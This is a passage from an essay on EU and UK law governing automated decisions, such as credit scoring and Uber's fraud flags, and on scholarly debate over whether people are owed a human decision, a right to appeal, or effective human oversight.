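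The word "solely" leaves a way round the ban. A lender could buy a score from another company and have an employee refuse everybody whose score was low. The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which wouldn't reveal how it had weighted the applicant's data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

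The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would lack protection, because the agency would deny having decided anything and the lender wouldn't know how the score was produced. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if the affected person never invokes it. It remains unclear how strongly the lender must draw on the score. By similar reasoning, the NarxCare score might count as the decision about a patient's painkillers if doctors in the EU used it and hardly dared to depart from it.

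In February 2025 the Court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the machine actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. The case concerned an Austrian who had failed an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract that cost about €10 a month. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the material to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

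### Real and token review

Organisations can also claim that a human took part in the decision. Uber made this claim after its systems flagged four drivers for suspected fraud and the company closed their accounts. A lower court accepted in 2021 that Uber's staff had made these decisions, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the claim in April 2023.

Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that the appeal court found Uber hadn't demonstrated meaningful human intervention in three of the four drivers' cases. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the automated outcome.

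The court asked whether Uber's reviewers could have found a mistake and corrected it. This is a sensible test because it doesn't depend on how often reviewers disagree with the machine, and a reviewer might agree every time because the machine was always right. The court also put the burden of proof on Uber, which matters because the drivers couldn't see what went on inside the company.

The call workers in Allegheny County would probably pass this test, since they had their own evidence and could depart from the score. The doctor who uses NarxCare is a harder case, because she has met the patient and has formal authority to prescribe, but risks her licence if she does. A court that asked only about information and authority might miss that risk, so it should also ask what happens to reviewers who go against the score.

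Drivers can't challenge a review they know nothing about. In separate cases, six Uber drivers and a group of drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, used their right under the GDPR to see their personal data. The Uber drivers wanted to know how the company matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. The same appeal court ordered both companies to hand over specified data and meaningful information about some of their automated systems.

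### Proposed changes to Article 22

The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. At present, a person can argue that automation wasn't "necessary" for the contract because a human could have made the decision just as effectively. Under the proposal, that argument would no longer be enough to show that automation was unnecessary.

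Two researchers applied the proposal to past cases for the European Trade Union Institute, and Turki summarises the results. Under the proposal, Uber could argue that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers even if a person could have done that work. Employers would also have broader grounds for refusing requests for personal data, for example when a worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute. The institute works for trade unions and can be expected to look for harm to workers, but its reading of the fraud case follows fairly directly from the new test. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention as a formality.

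National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have resisted part of this. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a draft that appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. The compromise explained in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), from April, keeps the ban with limited exceptions. But an accompanying recital, which guides how courts read the law, would loosen one of those exceptions in much the way the Commission wanted, because organisations would not have to show that only a machine could take the decision.

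None of this is law yet, so Article 22 still applies in its original form. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament must agree its own before the two can negotiate (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Parliament's talks have paused because its largest political group is divided, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' federation.

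### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, education and policing. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, "disregard, override or reverse" the output in any particular situation, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

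All these powers belong to the overseer. The organisation using the system chooses the overseer and must give them the necessary competence, training and authority, but Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to listen to anybody. If an employer's system rejected Owen for a job, somebody at the company could reverse the rejection, but he couldn't use Article 14 to make them consider doing so. Article 86 would entitle him to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

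The EU has also postponed these duties. The AI half of the Digital Omnibus became law much faster than the half on personal data, and entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The duties for systems used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The postponed chapter includes Article 14. Article 86 is in another chapter but depends on the same high-risk classification, so it isn't clear how useful it will be before December 2027.

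### The British version

Ruth's loan falls under British law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. Organisations may now generally take significant decisions by machine alone, but tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

In exchange, the bank must tell Ruth about the decision, let her make her case, have a person intervene if she asks, and let her contest the result. These duties apply unless there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. If they set the standard low, the bank could avoid the safeguards by having an employee glance at each refusal.

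| Law | Who can object | When they can do so | What must follow | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The affected person, though the ban doesn't depend on an objection | Before or after the decision | No decision by machine alone unless an exception applies; under the contract and consent exceptions, human intervention and a chance to contest | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The overseer chosen by the organisation | While the system is in use | The overseer must be able to reverse the output, but needn't do so | From 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and similar uses |
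| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The affected person | After the decision | Information, a hearing, human intervention on request and a chance to contest | Since February 2026 |

Britain has in effect moved from requiring a person's approval to giving them a veto. If Ruth does nothing, the refusal stands. The Act provides two of the things a veto right needs, notice and a way to object, but Ruth bears the burden of delay, since she has no loan and her mother has no bathroom while she waits for an answer.

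### Whether people need a human decision

The legal scholars Aziz Huq and Cary Coglianese think the law should protect a right to a good decision, whoever or whatever makes it, instead of a right to a human one. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq examined the possible grounds for a right to a human decision from governments and rejected them all. Coglianese defends Huq's conclusion in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review.

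Huq compares machines with real officials, who also have faults. Police often stop people in the street without giving reasons, and the US Supreme Court turns away most appeals without any, so the complaint that machines can't explain themselves often applies to officials too. Machine bias often comes from learning from biased human decisions, and engineers can, at least in principle, correct it mathematically. Huq concludes that if a tool is flawed, people are due a better tool rather than a "reliably unreliable" human.

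The argument from dignity can favour machines too. A person who claims benefits may have to lay out their failings before a powerful stranger who judges them in a few minutes and may dislike them. Huq thinks an impersonal decision could be less humiliating. Coglianese adds that many people already prefer automation, and mentions that eBay customers who use its automated system for disputes are more inclined to come back than those who never have a dispute. (People who buy a lot are also more likely to have disputes, so the comparison doesn't show that they enjoyed the system.)

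Huq's case is persuasive against putting a worse human in place of a better machine. It is weaker against a right to appeal, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects some of its mistakes but also overturns some of its correct decisions. If the reviewer is equally accurate on both kinds of case, review reduces the total number of mistakes only above a certain level of accuracy:

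| Cases reviewed | Machine's mistakes among them | Accuracy the reviewer must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 95% |
| 100 from people who appeal | 30 | 70% |
| 40 from people who appeal with evidence | 30 | 25% |

To improve on the machine's decisions, someone who reviews every case has to be more accurate than the machine, but someone who hears only appeals can be much less accurate, because people who know their own circumstances have picked out the doubtful cases. In the last row, even a reviewer who tossed a coin would correct 15 mistakes and make five. A right to object can therefore be part of a right to a better decision. It doesn't correct mistakes in people's favour, since nobody appeals against being given a loan that should have been refused, and it doesn't help people who don't know how to appeal.

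Huq and Coglianese would put more weight on testing and auditing the whole system. Audits can reveal patterns that no single applicant could see, such as a higher rate of wrongful refusals in one part of a city. But an audit showing that the system is good on average doesn't give Ruth a way to report that the debt isn't hers. An audit also can't determine what "good" means. Deciding how many safe borrowers to refuse for each default avoided is a fundamental choice between values, and Huq accepts that machines may be worse at such choices.

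#### Someone who grasps the stakes

Susienka believes that even when a machine decides correctly, people are owed a decision from someone who understands what it will do to their life and takes responsibility for it. A defendant facing life in prison, for example, is entitled to this from a judge. Susienka calls it "bearing the moral weight". It is part of recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are owed simply as people. A machine can't give this respect, and neither can an official who merely reads out the machine's answer.

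Judges and doctors already have duties to particular people, so it is clear who ought to be responsible for decisions about them. Susienka also objects to judging people by statistics, because a defendant deserves a judgement about their own case. A prediction based on their postcode and their parents' behaviour is about people who resemble them in a few ways.

People who delegate decisions to machines also lose a chance to question the rules being applied. Susienka cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who thinks that in a free society, stating what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence in person may start to doubt the law behind it. If software imposed the same sentence correctly ten thousand times, that doubt might never arise. This concern about institutions is sound even if the machines make no mistakes. It also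 conflicts with the view of Danaher, who wants machines to relieve people of tragic choices because those choices weigh on them.

Susienka doubts that having a human sign off on decisions would solve the problem. Reviewers are under pressure to agree with the machine, and Karen Yeung warned in a 2019 report for the Council of Europe that they can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they only partly control.

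Huq has already given the best reply, that real officials often don't feel the weight of their decisions either. An official with sixty files to clear by five o'clock may feel nothing about any of them, and insisting on a human decision could leave people waiting for years. Human experts also use a kind of statistics when they compare a patient with earlier ones. Susienka concedes that people whom their country's courts have long treated unfairly might prefer a machine, and wouldn't deny them one. The proposed right covers only some high-stakes decisions, probably about liberty, health and relationships, and the public should decide which.

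It is hard to dismiss the narrower claim that, before the state imprisons someone, a human should at least have understood the case, endorsed the sentence and told the defendant so. A bank owes much less to an applicant it refuses a loan, though the applicant would still want somebody to correct any errors in the bank's records.

#### What people expect to miss

Woodruff and colleagues offer some evidence about what people would want from a human. In late 2019 they held five three-hour workshops with 60 members of the public in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US. Participants discussed imaginary systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and helping the police. They typically had to choose between a more accurate system and one that offered more explanation and chances to appeal.

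People didn't want a human for every decision. Several were happy for a machine to fine drivers who ran a red light, and many put accuracy first when the decision concerned a stroke. But they also described what Woodruff and colleagues call negotiability, which neither being given reasons nor an ordinary appeal would provide. A person who negotiates may accept that the decision was correct under the rules and ask for an exception anyway, whereas contesting a decision means claiming that the organisation has its facts wrong or has misapplied its rules.

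One British participant imagined asking an employer for a month's trial, explaining that they met only some of the criteria but learned fast. An American described a parent who suddenly has huge medical bills because their child fell out of a tree. Two Americans agreed that a credit card company may give different answers at eleven and at one o'clock, depending on who picks up the phone, and saw this as an extra chance. One participant preferred a less accurate police system because people would trust it less and so might not use its results as evidence.

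Negotiation can lead to favouritism. Another American missed the days when a bank manager could lend to someone because he knew and trusted their family. Such a manager presumably lent less to families he didn't know or didn't like. Rules exist partly to prevent this, and Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between rules and negotiation. An organisation could reduce it by recording all exceptions and checking who gets them.

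The participants were mostly reacting to invented situations, so the study can't show what people miss after a machine has actually refused them. They were also thinking of the rigid software of 2019. Ruth could explain to a current language model that she fell behind on a bill while her mother was in hospital, and it might respond more patiently than a tired clerk. But this would help her only if the bank had authorised the model to make exceptions. The Amsterdam court asked whether reviewers had the authority to change the outcome, and the same question applies to a machine that handles appeals.

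#### Oversight as an alibi

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that most people can't provide the oversight the policies require. The policies then do harm by making flawed systems look safe. An agency can adopt a tool it couldn't defend on its merits, promise that a person will check the results, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

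Much of the evidence on approvals supports this. For example, the paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through. If a legislature allowed a risky system because someone would be watching it, results like these would remove its reason for doing so.

Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show by experiment that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. This reverses the usual order, in which the agency adopts the system and the people affected have to discover its faults.

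The best reply is that people need a remedy for systems already in use. The three Uber drivers won because the law required human involvement and a court ruled that token involvement was not enough. Without that requirement, they would have had to challenge the fraud detection system itself, with far less information than Uber had. The Allegheny workers also show that oversight can work if the overseers have their own evidence. Green's plan is for governments, which are accountable to voters for the software they use in a way that banks are not.

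However, the demand for evidence would suit a bank. The bank could slip some refusals it knew were mistaken into the appeals and count how many its reviewers reversed. If they reversed about one in seven, as the paid testers did, the bank could hardly tell Ruth that a human had reviewed her application.
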